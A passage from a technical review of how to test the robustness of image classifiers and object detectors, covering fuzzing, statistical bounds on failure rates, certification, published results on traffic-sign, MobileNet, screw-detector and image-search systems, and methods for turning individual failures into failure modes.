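| Contrast | factor of 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 32,512 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 225,552 |
| Scaling | factor of 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | 788,544 |
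| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 810,000 |

The paper's introduction gives 95,496 as the number of rotations needed for a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, but the detailed results show that this number is for the smaller size. The larger picture needs more than twice as many.

On a laptop with a graphics processor, testing one picture on the network VGG-19 took 5 seconds for brightness and about 12 minutes for rotation over a range of 4°. At that speed, testing 10,000 pictures for rotation would take 83 days. The number of crossings grows roughly in proportion to the range, so rotations of up to 15° in either direction would need around 700,000 tests per picture. A smaller picture, of 100 by 100 pixels, needs only 8,370 tests for the 4° range.

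Combining transformations multiplies the counts. Testing all pairs of 200 brightness values and 95,496 rotations would take about 19 million tests per picture. These counts apply when the program moves each pixel to the nearest grid position. With bilinear interpolation, the averaged pixel values change at many more angles, so there would be many more rotations to test.

Pei and colleagues also compared enumeration with gradient search for brightness changes, and enumeration found up to 64.8 times as many violations. That comparison counts every failing transformation, and enumeration finds all of them by design, but the robustness score depends only on whether each picture has at least one failure.

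### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Other tools use fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on many altered inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing makes further changes to any altered input that causes the program to run code earlier inputs did not reach. A neural network runs nearly the same code on every picture, so TensorFuzz and DeepHunter, two well-known fuzzing tools for networks, monitor activity inside the network instead.

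*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) describes fuzzing as a loop. The fuzzer starts with a queue of correctly classified pictures, called seeds. It picks one, applies a transformation such as fog or blur, and gives the changed picture to the network. If the network misclassifies the picture, the fuzzer records a failure. If the answer is still correct but the picture produces new internal activity, the fuzzer adds it to the queue and may change it again. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.

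A coverage criterion defines what counts as new activity. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output has exceeded a threshold for at least one test picture. A finer version divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections, often 1,500, and counts how many sections the tests have reached.

Neuron coverage is a weak measure of failure because a neuron can cross its threshold when the network's answer is correct. A wrong answer may also leave coverage unchanged, if it activates only neurons that earlier pictures had already activated. Harel-Canada and colleagues raised the problem in a 2020 paper, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, and Vekariya and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have questioned coverage criteria as measures of test quality.

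One study compared seven criteria, three ways of choosing seeds and four collections of pictures, which makes 84 combinations. Four of the criteria use the numbers in the network's final layer to measure how far a picture lies from the training pictures. The simplest, latent space class dispersion, measures the distance from the average training picture of the same class.

The choice of criterion made little difference to the coverage the tests reached or to how useful the failures were for retraining. On the German traffic signs, guiding the search by neuron coverage produced 81.8% neuron coverage, the lowest of the seven criteria, while guiding it by class dispersion produced 85.6%. But the choice had a large effect on running time, which averaged about two hours with class dispersion, about 19 hours with neuron coverage and more than two days with the finer version of neuron coverage.

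These results support using a criterion that takes little compute, if a tester uses one at all. The more basic criticism remains unanswered, because all 84 combinations used some form of coverage. We can't tell whether the guidance helped without a comparison against random transformations chosen without coverage and given the same time.

How seeds were chosen mattered much more. TensorFuzz chooses from a small pool made up mostly of the newest pictures in the queue, so it keeps returning to descendants of the same few seeds. DeepHunter lowers a picture's chance of being chosen each time it uses that picture. Vekariya and colleagues added Equalized Sampling, which allows at most 100 changes per original seed. On average, the fuzzer found failures for 7% of the seeds with TensorFuzz's method, 65% with DeepHunter's and 78% with Equalized Sampling.

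Since every seed was correctly classified, the share of seeds without a failure has the same form as a robustness score. For the CIFAR-100 network, that share was about 90% with TensorFuzz's method and less than 1% in the best case with Equalized Sampling. The same kind of network would therefore look very robust or not robust at all, depending on how the fuzzer chose its seeds. Some seeds may also never have been used, because the house-number dataset supplied 24,166 seeds and each run had only 15,000 iterations.

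A fuzzer chooses pictures for their effect on the network instead of drawing them at random, so the share of altered pictures that fail isn't an average failure rate. Repeated changes can also take a picture beyond the declared range. Fuzzing is therefore more useful for collecting failures than for measuring how common they are.

### How certain is a measured rate?

A tester who finds 390 failures in 1,000 random draws estimates the average failure rate at 39%. Another 1,000 draws would give a slightly different number. When m of n independent draws fail and p̂ = m/n, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

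p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 390 failures in 1,000 draws, the interval runs from 36% to 42%. With 10,000 draws and the same rate, it would run from 38% to 40%. Halving the width takes four times as many draws.

The formula requires independent tests. Ten rotations of each of 1,000 photographs make 10,000 tests, but they provide less information than single rotations of 10,000 different photographs, because two rotations of the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, each photograph fails on all ten rotations or none, and the extra nine add no information. Calculating the share of failures for each photograph and basing the interval on how much those shares vary corrects for this.

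A robustness score needs an interval as well. If 900 of 1,000 correctly classified photographs survive the search for failures, the score is 90%, with an interval of about 88% to 92%. The interval accounts for the choice of photographs but not for failures that the search missed. The true score could be 60%, and testing more photographs with an equally weak search would not reveal this.

The interval formula breaks down when a test finds no failures, because it then gives a width of zero. A different calculation works. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

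(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n random draws without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For example, 1,000 draws without a failure show that the rate is below about 0.3%, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

The bound applies to the average failure rate if each draw used a new photograph, but only to the failing share of one sign's rotations if every draw rotated that same sign. For small n the approximation is poor, but the exact equation still works. Ten draws without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failing share above 26%, so passing worst-of-10 is weak evidence about any one photograph.

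### Failures too rare for random draws

Random draws become expensive when failures are very rare. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called multi-level splitting, which breaks one tiny probability into several larger ones. It needs a number s that shows how close the network is to failing. For a classifier, s can be the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct label, so the network fails when s reaches zero. The method has four steps:

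1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and calculate s for each.
2. Keep the tenth of the inputs with the highest values, and use the lowest value among them as the new level.
3. Copy the remaining inputs until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, and reject any step that takes s below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, and multiply the shares that passed each level.

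If 10% of the inputs pass each of the first five levels and 30% pass the last one, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million, even though no single stage requires sampling an event rarer than one in ten.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal analysis had already shown that the network violated 172 of 500 properties. Plain sampling, with 10 billion random draws per property, found no violation for 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, and a typical run took about 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. On a much larger image classifier, with about two million parameters, the estimates from splitting agreed with those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling was practical.

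Splitting stops and reports zero when its estimate falls below a limit the tester sets, so a zero does not prove that the property holds. The image experiments changed pixel values and did not include rotations. Splitting might miss a narrow band of failing angles between safe ones, because it relies on finding inputs that come gradually closer to failure and the loss for rotations has many separate peaks. Rotations alone have so few parameters that a fine grid may be simpler.

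Another way to study rare failures is importance sampling, in which the tester draws more often from regions where failures seem likely, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the extra sampling. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposes finding these regions by calculating an overestimate of the region where the network could violate the property. The goal is probabilistic robustness, meaning that the property holds with a probability of at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn as in normal use. Webb and colleagues preferred splitting because importance sampling works poorly when an input has many dimensions.

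### Weighting by conditions of use

An average failure rate also depends on how the tester samples the transformations. Sampling angles evenly between −15° and 15° gives 14° as much weight as 1°, but most photographs from a well-mounted camera are nearly upright. If failures occur mainly at large angles, the rate in use will be lower than the rate in the test. The robustness score doesn't depend on this weighting, because one failure anywhere in the range counts in full. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict how often a car will misread a sign.

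Reliability engineers describe the expected conditions with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, applied this to neural networks by dividing the possible inputs into small cells. If wᵢ is the probability that an input comes from cell i and λᵢ is the failure rate within that cell, the overall rate is:

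λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

For example, suppose a car takes 80% of its sign photographs in daylight, 15% at dusk and 5% at night, and the network fails on 1% of the daylight photographs, 4% of the dusk ones and 20% of the night ones. The overall failure rate is 0.8% + 0.6% + 1.0% = 2.4%. A test with equal numbers of photographs from each condition would give 8.3%. Night photographs account for more of the failures than daylight photographs do, although they make up only 5% of the total.

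Both the weights and the failure rates are estimates, so Zhao and colleagues combined their uncertainties into an upper limit on λ. Their main example had two numbers as input, which they could divide into 250 × 250 cells. This is impractical for photographs, because dividing each pixel of a 32 by 32 greyscale picture into only "dark" and "light" would give 2¹⁰²⁴ cells. A tester has to use broad conditions such as dusk or rain instead. The weights may also be wrong, because developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each class, whatever the proportions on the road.

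Safety engineers need such limits to decide whether a system may operate. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied obstacle detection for driverless freight trains, with a target of fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this directly would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or more than 3,400 years for a single train. The researchers instead estimated the error rate of each detector and calculated the risk for a system with three detection units, which stops the train safely unless all three agree. They concluded that slow freight trains could meet the target with cameras alone. The calculation assumes that the units fail independently, which would be doubtful if their networks were trained on similar photographs.

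### What a pass means beside a certificate

Certified robustness means a mathematical proof that no failure exists within the declared range. For rotations, one way to prove this is to calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can take as the angle varies over a small interval. The program carries these limits through the network, layer by layer, to find limits on the final scores. If the lower limit for the correct label is above the upper limit for every other label, the network gives the correct label at every angle in the interval. Repeating this for neighbouring intervals can cover the whole range.

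The photograph may still be robust when the proof fails, because limits on separate pixels allow combinations that no rotation can produce. For example, two pixels may each be dark at some angle but never at the same one. The calculation still has to allow for both being dark at once. Smaller intervals reduce this problem but take more time. Large networks make the limits looser and require more computation. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues ran out of memory calculating certificates for the larger changes to pixel values, even though the network was small.

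A search and a certificate therefore limit the true robustness score from opposite sides:

certified share ≤ true robustness score ≤ share that survived the search

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 sign photographs correctly. A search finds failures for 120 of them, and a program certifies 700 others. The remaining 180 are undecided, so the true score for these photographs lies between 70% and 88%. A stronger search can lower the upper limit, and tighter calculations can raise the lower one. VeriVis leaves no photographs undecided when a transformation has few enough distinct results.

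A certificate applies only to the transformation as the program defines it, including the interpolation and the colour of the empty corners. It also covers only the photographs examined, so a claim about new photographs still needs statistics. If 300 randomly chosen photographs all receive certificates, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the property holds for at least 99% of photographs from the same source. If the same 300 had only passed worst-of-10, the rule would give the same confidence only that at least 99% of photographs would pass worst-of-10. That could be true even if every photograph failed on 0.1% of its range and the true robustness score were therefore zero.

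## What failure rates have been measured?

Measured robustness scores range from almost 100% to almost zero, sometimes for the same network. The traffic-sign study by Berghoff and colleagues reports both extremes. Newer studies from 2026 test a robot that looks for screws, image search, and models that answer questions about pictures. Each study counts failures differently, and the counting method matters as much as the percentages.

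### Two traffic-sign networks

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the company LatticeFlow carried out the traffic-sign study. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* dates it to 2020 and describes it as the office's first investigation of how far testers can check such a system's reliability in different environmental conditions. The article appeared in 2021, and a longer technical report gives the exact range for every property.

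The researchers used the German traffic-sign collection, which has 39,209 photographs for training, 12,630 for testing and 43 classes of sign. They trained two networks:

| | Pre-trained network | Self-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Inception-v3, a large image classifier | a smaller version of Inception-v3 |
| Earlier training | ImageNet | none |
| Input size | 299 × 299 pixels | 32 × 32 pixels |
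| Accuracy on unmodified signs | 99.0% | 97.4% |

During training, they randomly cropped the photographs to between 60% and 100% of the original side length, rotated them by up to 15° in either direction, and changed their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue by a factor of up to 0.1. They also converted about one photograph in ten, chosen at random, to greyscale.

The results are robustness scores, so they leave out signs that a network misread from the start. Both networks scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, for rotation, and for colour changes such as brightness and hue. For the self-trained network, a score of exactly 93.9% would mean that the search found a failure for about 750 of the 12,300 signs it had first read correctly. Counting the signs it misread from the start as well, it would have read about 91.5% of all test signs correctly throughout the search. (The article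 also mentions a score of 86.5% for rotation, but only in an invented example that explains the measure.)

Training probably explains part of these high scores, because both networks were trained on tilted and recoloured signs. Berghoff and colleagues found that robustness to a property depended at least partly on how well the training data or the augmentation covered it. But training can't explain the scores entirely, because the augmentation did not include Gaussian noise. The scores are also much higher than the 3% that Engstrom and colleagues' results give for CIFAR-10. Their search rotated the pictures up to twice as far and shifted them at the same time, so the difference doesn't show that signs are easier to recognise than other objects.

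Scores were much lower when the search could change individual pixels. When it could change a small number of pixels by any amount, the self-trained network failed on more than a third of the signs. When it could change every pixel, but only slightly, the self-trained network passed on about half of the signs and the pre-trained one on virtually none, even though the pre-trained network was more accurate. Its larger input may have contributed, because a picture of 299 by 299 pixels gives the search 87 times as many colour values to adjust as one of 32 by 32. The researchers say they took resolution into account in the tests, but still attribute some of the differences between the networks to it.

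We can learn little about ordinary driving from a near-zero score under tiny pixel changes, because a camera is very unlikely to produce the exact pattern that the search finds. The low scores for uneven brightness and stickers are more worrying, because both occur on real streets. Berghoff and colleagues describe robustness to stickers as very low.

### Shifts and changes of scale together

The study also tested properties in pairs, and most pairs had lower scores than the properties did separately. For translation alone the score was 94.7%, and for scaling alone it was 93.0%. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the share of signs that survived both would be:

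0.947 × 0.930 = 88.1%

The measured score for the pair was 85.5%, so the combination did more damage than independent failures would.

The comparison used earlier for rotated and shifted digits doesn't require the failures to be independent. The network failed on 5.3% of the signs under translation alone and 7.0% under scaling alone, so at most 12.3% failed at least one of these tests. When the search combined the two, 14.5% failed. At least 2.2% of the signs, or roughly 270 photographs, therefore passed both separate tests and failed only when shifted and scaled together. This assumes that all three scores belong to the same network and that the ranges of translation and scaling stayed the same.

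Berghoff and colleagues trained both networks with very limited resources and expect the networks in real cars to be more robust on average. BSI began a further project in 2022 to develop requirements and tools for auditing AI systems in vehicles.

### Complete tests of an ImageNet classifier

A search can miss failures, so the traffic-sign scores are upper limits. Pei and colleagues avoided this problem with VeriVis, which tries every distinct result of a transformation. They ran it on MobileNet, a compact image classifier, with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and four transformations. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median value in a small box around it. Erosion uses the darkest value in the box, and dilation uses the brightest. Reflection flips the picture left to right, top to bottom, or both.

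| Transformation | Versions of each picture | Pictures with no violation | Possible robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 4 | 28.5% | 0% to 40% |
| Dilation | 4 | 31.0% | 2% to 44% |
| Reflection | 3 | 32.8% | 5% to 46% |
| Erosion | 4 | 34.6% | 8% to 49% |

VeriVis uses MobileNet's own answer for the original picture as the reference, so the third column is not a robustness score. MobileNet's accuracy was 70.7%, so some of the pictures with no violation may be ones it misclassified.

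The last column gives the range of possible robustness scores. For erosion, MobileNet's classification stayed the same for 34.6% of the pictures. The highest possible score assumes that all of these were classified correctly, which gives 34.6 / 70.7 = 49%. The lowest assumes that they included all of the misclassified 29.3%, which leaves 5.3 / 70.7, or about 8%. So under erosion MobileNet kept the right answer for fewer than half of the pictures it had classified correctly, although each transformation had only three or four versions.

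Some of these failures matter less than others. Two of the three reflections turn the picture upside down, and few photographs in ordinary use are upside down. The property also required the top label to stay the same. When Pei and colleagues accepted either of the two highest-ranked labels for the original picture, the number of violations dropped sharply.

They also counted how many versions of each picture caused a violation, but used only ten pictures per test. For rotations between −2° and 2°, 5% to 27% of the distinct rotated pictures changed the label, depending on which of six ImageNet classifiers they tested. They also tested commercial services from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon with 200 brightness changes, and 13% to 50% of those changes altered the top label, depending on the service. With ten pictures, one unusually fragile picture can raise the average by up to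 ten percentage points, so these figures are too imprecise to rank the services.

The brightness figures are close to an average failure rate, except that the reference is the system's own answer. The rotation figures also differ from an average because VeriVis counts each distinct result once, although some results cover a wider interval of angles and a random angle would produce them more often.

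Widening the range of rotations raised the share of tests that failed as well as the number of tests. For one network that steers a car, extending the range from 2° to 3° in each direction increased the average number of violations from 1,361 to 3,573. The range grew by half but violations grew by a factor of 2.6, so a failure rate measured at 2° can't simply be scaled up to 15°.

### Screw detectors in a repair robot

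More recent evidence comes from a robot that takes old laptops apart for resale. It must first find the screws, and a mistake can damage the laptop. In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors that the Danish Technological Institute had trained for this job. A detector draws a box around each object, labels it, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.

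The transformation adds a soft-edged patch of colour near the objects. Seven numbers control it: two for its position, one for its radius, one for the softness of its edge, and three for the change in red, green and blue. The radius can be up to 80 pixels, and each colour value can change by up to 48 on a scale of 0 to 255.

An evolutionary search called PROBE looks for patches that disrupt object detection but are hard to see. It starts with 40 random patches, then repeatedly combines and alters the better ones, for a total of 20,000 attempts. It tries at once to lower confidence in correct detections, make the boxes less accurate, and make the patch smaller and fainter. Each run ends with 40 patches, so ten runs give 400 for each photograph.

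The failure rate is the share of these final patches that cause an error. An error can be a missed object, a wrong label, a badly placed box, or several conflicting boxes for one object. For comparison, the researchers ran a random search with the same number of attempts.

| Detector's training data | PROBE, photographs from training | Random search, same photographs | PROBE, 25 new photographs | Random search, same 25 |
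|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 42.9% | 24.3% |
| Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 6.4% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| Extended with screw fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 0.7% |

As with fuzzing, none of these is an average failure rate. PROBE searches for damage, which raises the rate, but it also selects for faint patches, some of which are too weak to cause an error, and this lowers the rate. The random search produced as many final pictures as PROBE from the same number of attempts, so its rates also appear to come from selected pictures.

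The first two columns use 802 photographs from the detectors' training data, divided unevenly among the three detectors. The other two columns allow a fairer comparison because all three were tested on the same 25 photographs, none of which were in their training data. PROBE's rates were higher on these 25 for every detector, which suggests that testing on training photographs made the detectors look more robust. But 25 photographs are too few for a precise estimate.

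The third detector had the lowest rate in every column, and patches designed for the other two detectors caused it to make errors in at most 2.4% of cases. It had the fewest training pictures, 419, but the widest mix of augmentation, with flips, crops, rotations and blur. Its training pictures also had different subjects from the other detectors', so the study can't show which of these differences made it more robust.

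Isaku and colleagues also checked whether a detector's output stayed stable when a patch caused no error. They counted a violation if the detector's confidence changed by more than 0.05. For the detector trained only on black screws, 17.8% of these patches led to a violation. Counting those as failures too would raise its failure rate from 26.3% to 39.4%. The researchers applied the same limit to the overlap between the detector's box and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. By that measure, the detector trained on screws and other objects was the least stable, with violations for 17.5% of the patches that caused no error.

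### Can these rates go on one scale?

The robot's 26.3% is a share of patches, whereas the traffic-sign scores are shares of photographs. The number of failing patches does, however, limit what share of the robot's photographs could have had no failure. The black-screws detector failed on 34,880 patches. Each photograph had 400 patches, so the failures came from at least 88 of the 331 photographs. They could have come from all 331 if each had about 105 failing patches. The share of photographs with no failure is therefore between 0% and 73%. For the detector with fixtures, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 89%.

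The screw detectors aren't necessarily less robust than the traffic-sign networks, even though all of these values are below the 93.9% that both traffic-sign networks reached for rotation. PROBE made 200,000 attempts per photograph to find a damaging patch, and one wrong box among several objects counted as a failure. The transformations also differ, and there is no common scale for comparing 15° of tilt with a patch of colour. Comparisons are safer within a study, where the photographs, range and search stay the same.

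### Image search

Image search needs a different property, because it returns many pictures instead of one label. The system turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and returns the pictures whose embeddings are closest to the query's. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested two embedding models, the commercial Amazon Titan and the open-source OpenCLIP. The researchers collected about 50 ways of altering a picture and applied nearly all of them to CIFAR-10, ImageNet and 20,000 pictures from March Networks, the company that funded the work.

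The property requires every returned picture to belong to the same category as the query. Each picture from another category counts as one failure, so the failure rate is the share of wrong results, not the share of queries with a wrong result. The task is also stricter than ordinary image search, because the system has to return as many pictures as the category contains. For CIFAR-10 that is 2,000, counting the altered copy of each original, and a person who looks only at the first ten might see no mistakes.

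The comparison with unaltered pictures is hard to interpret. De Silva and colleagues report odds ratios, where the odds are the number of wrong results divided by the number of right ones. A ratio above 1 means that an alteration made failures more likely. PCA jitter changes the colours so slightly that the embeddings barely move, so its odds ratio should be close to 1. It is 1.000 on the March Networks pictures but 0.272 on CIFAR-10 with OpenCLIP, which would mean that the slight colour change made the search much more reliable.

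De Silva and colleagues point out that searches with altered copies return twice as many pictures as searches without them, which makes ratios below 1 common. They therefore compare the alterations only with one another. But the doubling can't fully explain the low ratio. If each copy sits right beside its original, doubling both the database and the number of results should return the same originals plus their copies, and the share of wrong results should hardly change. The unaltered CIFAR-10 run is therefore a poor baseline.

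PCA jitter is a better one, because it changes almost nothing and its searches return as many pictures as those of the other altered runs. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with OpenCLIP.

| Alteration | Wrong results out of 2,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PCA jitter | 572 | 29% |
| Brightness | 572 | 29% |
| Vertical flip | 855 | 43% |
| Rotation by 30° | 1,010 | 50% |
| Simulated weather | 1,131 | 57% |

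Compared with this baseline, brightness had no visible effect, while a rotation of 30° raised the rate of wrong results by about 22 percentage points. The pattern was similar for Titan, with 990 wrong results for rotation and 836 for the flip. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between categories. For brightness, the standard deviation of the number of wrong results across the ten categories was 316, more than half the mean.

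Some of the weather failures are probably false. On CIFAR-10, the simulated weather changed the pictures so much that the average similarity between the embeddings of an original and its copy was only 0.288, where 1 means identical. De Silva and colleagues say that a changed result may therefore be correct for the altered picture, and they treat the weather figures as upper limits. They also asked the model LLaVA to score how realistic the altered pictures looked. Pictures with changed brightness or contrast scored well. But rewording the instructions moved the scores by an average of 2.8 points out of 18, and a picture can look realistic even if it no longer belongs to its original category.

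The study also tested each alteration at only one strength, so a rotation of 15° might have done much less harm. The formal definition uses the altered picture as the query, but according to the description of the experiment, the queries were original photographs. That would test whether the system can find altered pictures, not whether it can search with one. The rotation result on the March Networks pictures also looks doubtful. The odds ratio is 0.885 with Titan but 0.102 with OpenCLIP, although the paper lists rotation as a change that affects OpenCLIP more.

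### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about pictures. Two studies from 2026 tested how these models handle rotation. Neither checked for rotation invariance by asking the same question about an upright picture and a rotated copy and comparing the answers.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. The images were letters and other characters, rotated by 10° to 90°. GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the true pairs for printed letters in Times New Roman and 70% for handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 79% and 55%. The models all rarely accepted false pairs, but they leaned towards answering "no". In a separate test with larger rotations, they did well on photographs but much worse on sketches.

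The 53% can't be converted into a failure rate for reading rotated text, because a missed pair is not a failure of invariance. A model might read both an upright and a tilted A correctly and still deny that one is a rotated copy of the other. It might also recognise the rotation but misread the letter.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) asked nine models, including Qwen3.5-VL-9B and Gemma3-4B, to predict what a picture would show after being rotated 180°. Many of the pictures change meaning when upside down. All nine did badly, and they also struggled to pick the rotated version from four candidates. The test did not measure invariance, because the right answer often has to change with the rotation.

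Neither study measured how often a correct answer becomes wrong when someone rotates, flips or recolours the picture, and neither covers models released since the summer of 2026. For the newest vision-language models, they therefore give no failure rate that can be compared with the traffic-sign scores.

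## How are single failures generalised into failure modes?

Developers can't tell from a list of failed tests what kind of photograph to collect next. For that they need to find a failure mode. To find failure modes in the smaller traffic-sign network they had trained themselves, Berghoff and colleagues compared the signs for which the search had found a failure with those for which it had found none. The network was less robust for signs in direct sunlight and for very dark photographs.

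Developers can act on both descriptions, such as by photographing more signs at noon and at dusk. The descriptions also suggest causes to check. For example, added brightness may have washed out the digits on sunlit signs, which would make those failures false.

The article names these two conditions but gives no failure rate for either. Without those rates, readers cannot tell whether the conditions make failure more likely or are just common across all inputs.

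### Comparing failures with passes

Suppose 40% of a network's failures involve dark photographs. If 40% of all tests used dark photographs, darkness makes no difference. If only 10% did, the network fails on dark photographs four times as often as it does on average. For any condition S, the calculation is:

P(failure | S) / P(failure) = P(S | failure) / P(S)

The left side is the failure rate under the condition divided by the overall failure rate. The right side is the condition's share of failures divided by its share of all tests. If the overall failure rate is 5% and the ratio for dark photographs is 4, the network fails on 20% of dark photographs and about 3.3% of the others. To find P(S), a tester must record passes as well as failures, and some of the best-known methods don't record passes.

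### Error tables

One way to look for the conditions under which a network fails is to record everything known about each failure. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues did this in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) for squeezeDet, a network that finds cars in pictures of roads. They generated each picture by placing one to three cars, from a library of 36 models, on one of 35 road backgrounds. Fourteen numbers control each picture, including the background, the position of each car, and the brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour of the whole image. Because the program places the cars, their correct locations are known for every picture.

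The researchers counted a picture as a failure if the network's precision or recall fell below 75%. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that the network finds. Both averaged about 98% on 750 ordinary test pictures from the same generator.

An error table has one row for each failure and one column for each attribute. The paper gives these rows as an illustration:

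| Environment | Background number | Car model | Distance | Sideways position | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 12 | Toyota | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Forest | 27 | BMW | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Forest | 11 | Toyota | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Some columns, such as the background number, are generator settings, while others, such as the environment, are descriptions that a person adds. "Forest" means more to a developer than "27", but the generator has no setting for it, so a developer who wants more forest pictures must look up which backgrounds show a forest.

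For columns without a natural order, Dreossi and colleagues counted recurring combinations of values. In a set of 500 failures, 13 combined a forest road with a white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. They summarised this as a failure to detect white cars driving away on forest roads.

Thirteen out of 500 is 2.6%, so by the formula above, this combination is a failure mode only if it appeared in fewer than 2.6% of all the generated pictures. The paper doesn't give that share. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of columns. Ten columns can be combined in 1,023 ways, each with many possible values, so the researchers suggest limiting how many columns the program combines.

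For columns whose values have an order, such as brightness or position, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data points vary most and expresses it as a list of weights, one per column. For the 500 failures, the sideways position of the first car had a weight of 0.74, brightness 0.45 and contrast 0.44.

Dreossi and colleagues interpret these weights in two incompatible ways. When they explain the method, they say that a large weight means the network fails whatever the value of that attribute, and a small weight means the value matters. But they conclude from the large weights above that the network is sensitive to position, brightness and contrast. In a later analysis, position again had the largest weight, 0.77, but they concluded that the network was less sensitive to position than to changes such as brightness. The weights can't show which interpretation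 is right, because they describe only the failures. If the generator varied position more widely than brightness, the failures would be more spread out in position even if neither attribute affected the network.

A more direct check is to generate new pictures that match the pattern and count how many fail. In that later analysis, the most common cars among the failures were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most common backgrounds were a narrow bridge in a forest, an indoor car park and a city centre. The researchers restricted the generator to the settings they had identified using the error table, as they also did to produce training data. They found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 when they drew settings at random from the whole range.

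The failure rate therefore rose from about 1% to 3.3%, which is the kind of evidence needed to establish a failure mode. However, a Halton sequence, which spreads its points evenly over the whole range and does not use the error table, found 287 failures. Even spacing and random draws over the same range should produce similar failure rates, so something other than the error table probably influenced these counts.

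### From a table to a rule

If the table includes passes, a program can search it for a rule. The table below gives ten tests of network A, the invented network that misread a sign rotated by 15°. Each test uses a different photograph, and a positive rotation means the sign leans to the right.

| Test | Light | Rotation | Speed limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dark | 14° | 50 | fail |
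| 2 | dark | 11° | 30 | fail |
| 3 | dark | 8° | 50 | fail |
| 4 | dark | 12° | 80 | fail |
| 5 | dark | −13° | 50 | pass |
| 6 | dark | 2° | 30 | pass |
| 7 | bright | 13° | 50 | pass |
| 8 | bright | 9° | 80 | pass |
| 9 | bright | 15° | 30 | pass |
| 10 | bright | −6° | 50 | fail |

Signs with a limit of 50 account for three of the five failures and two of the five passes, so a tester who looked only at the failures might suspect them too readily.

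A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that a program chooses one at a time. For each possible question, the program divides the tests into two groups, predicts the more common result in each group, and counts the wrong predictions. (Most programs use a finer measure of how mixed the groups are, but it gives the same tree here.)

1. Dividing the tests by light gives six dark tests, of which four failed, and four bright tests, of which one failed. Predicting "fail" for dark and "pass" for bright is wrong for three tests.
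2. The best question about rotation gives four wrong predictions, and so does the best one about the speed limit. The program therefore asks about light first.
3. Among the six dark tests, the four with rotations of 8° or more failed, and the two with rotations of −13° and 2° passed. A cut at 5°, halfway between 2° and 8°, separates them without error.

The resulting rule is that network A fails if the photograph is dark and the sign leans more than 5° to the right. The rule covers four of the five failures and none of the passes.

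Test 10 remains unexplained. The program could add a branch for bright photographs where the sign leans left, but that branch would be based on a single test. Testers usually prevent this by setting a minimum number of tests per branch. The cut at 5° is only a guess, because any value between 2° and 8° fits the table equally well.

Four failures in four tests don't prove that the network always fails under these conditions. If the true failure rate were 47%, all four tests would still fail about 5% of the time. The program also chose the rule because it fitted these ten tests, so the rule needs checking on new photographs.

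### Failures that form no tidy region

A decision tree works best when the failures lie close together in the parameter range. A failure map, which plots passes and failures against one or two parameters, shows whether they do. Liao (2024), in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, argues for visual patterns of this kind because an average score does not show where the errors occur. For example, a network may work well for rotations under 10° and badly beyond that. Its average will be poor, but it may still suit a camera that never tilts that far.

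Real failure maps are often less regular. Pei and colleagues plotted the violations they found in the image classifier MobileNet under two transformations, brightness changes and average smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the average of a small box around it. For the photograph they show, every box size above 6 pixels caused a violation, so a single threshold describes those failures. This is probably because enlarging the box removes more detail and doesn't bring any back. They found no obvious pattern in the brightness values that caused violations, and they report the same for most transformations.

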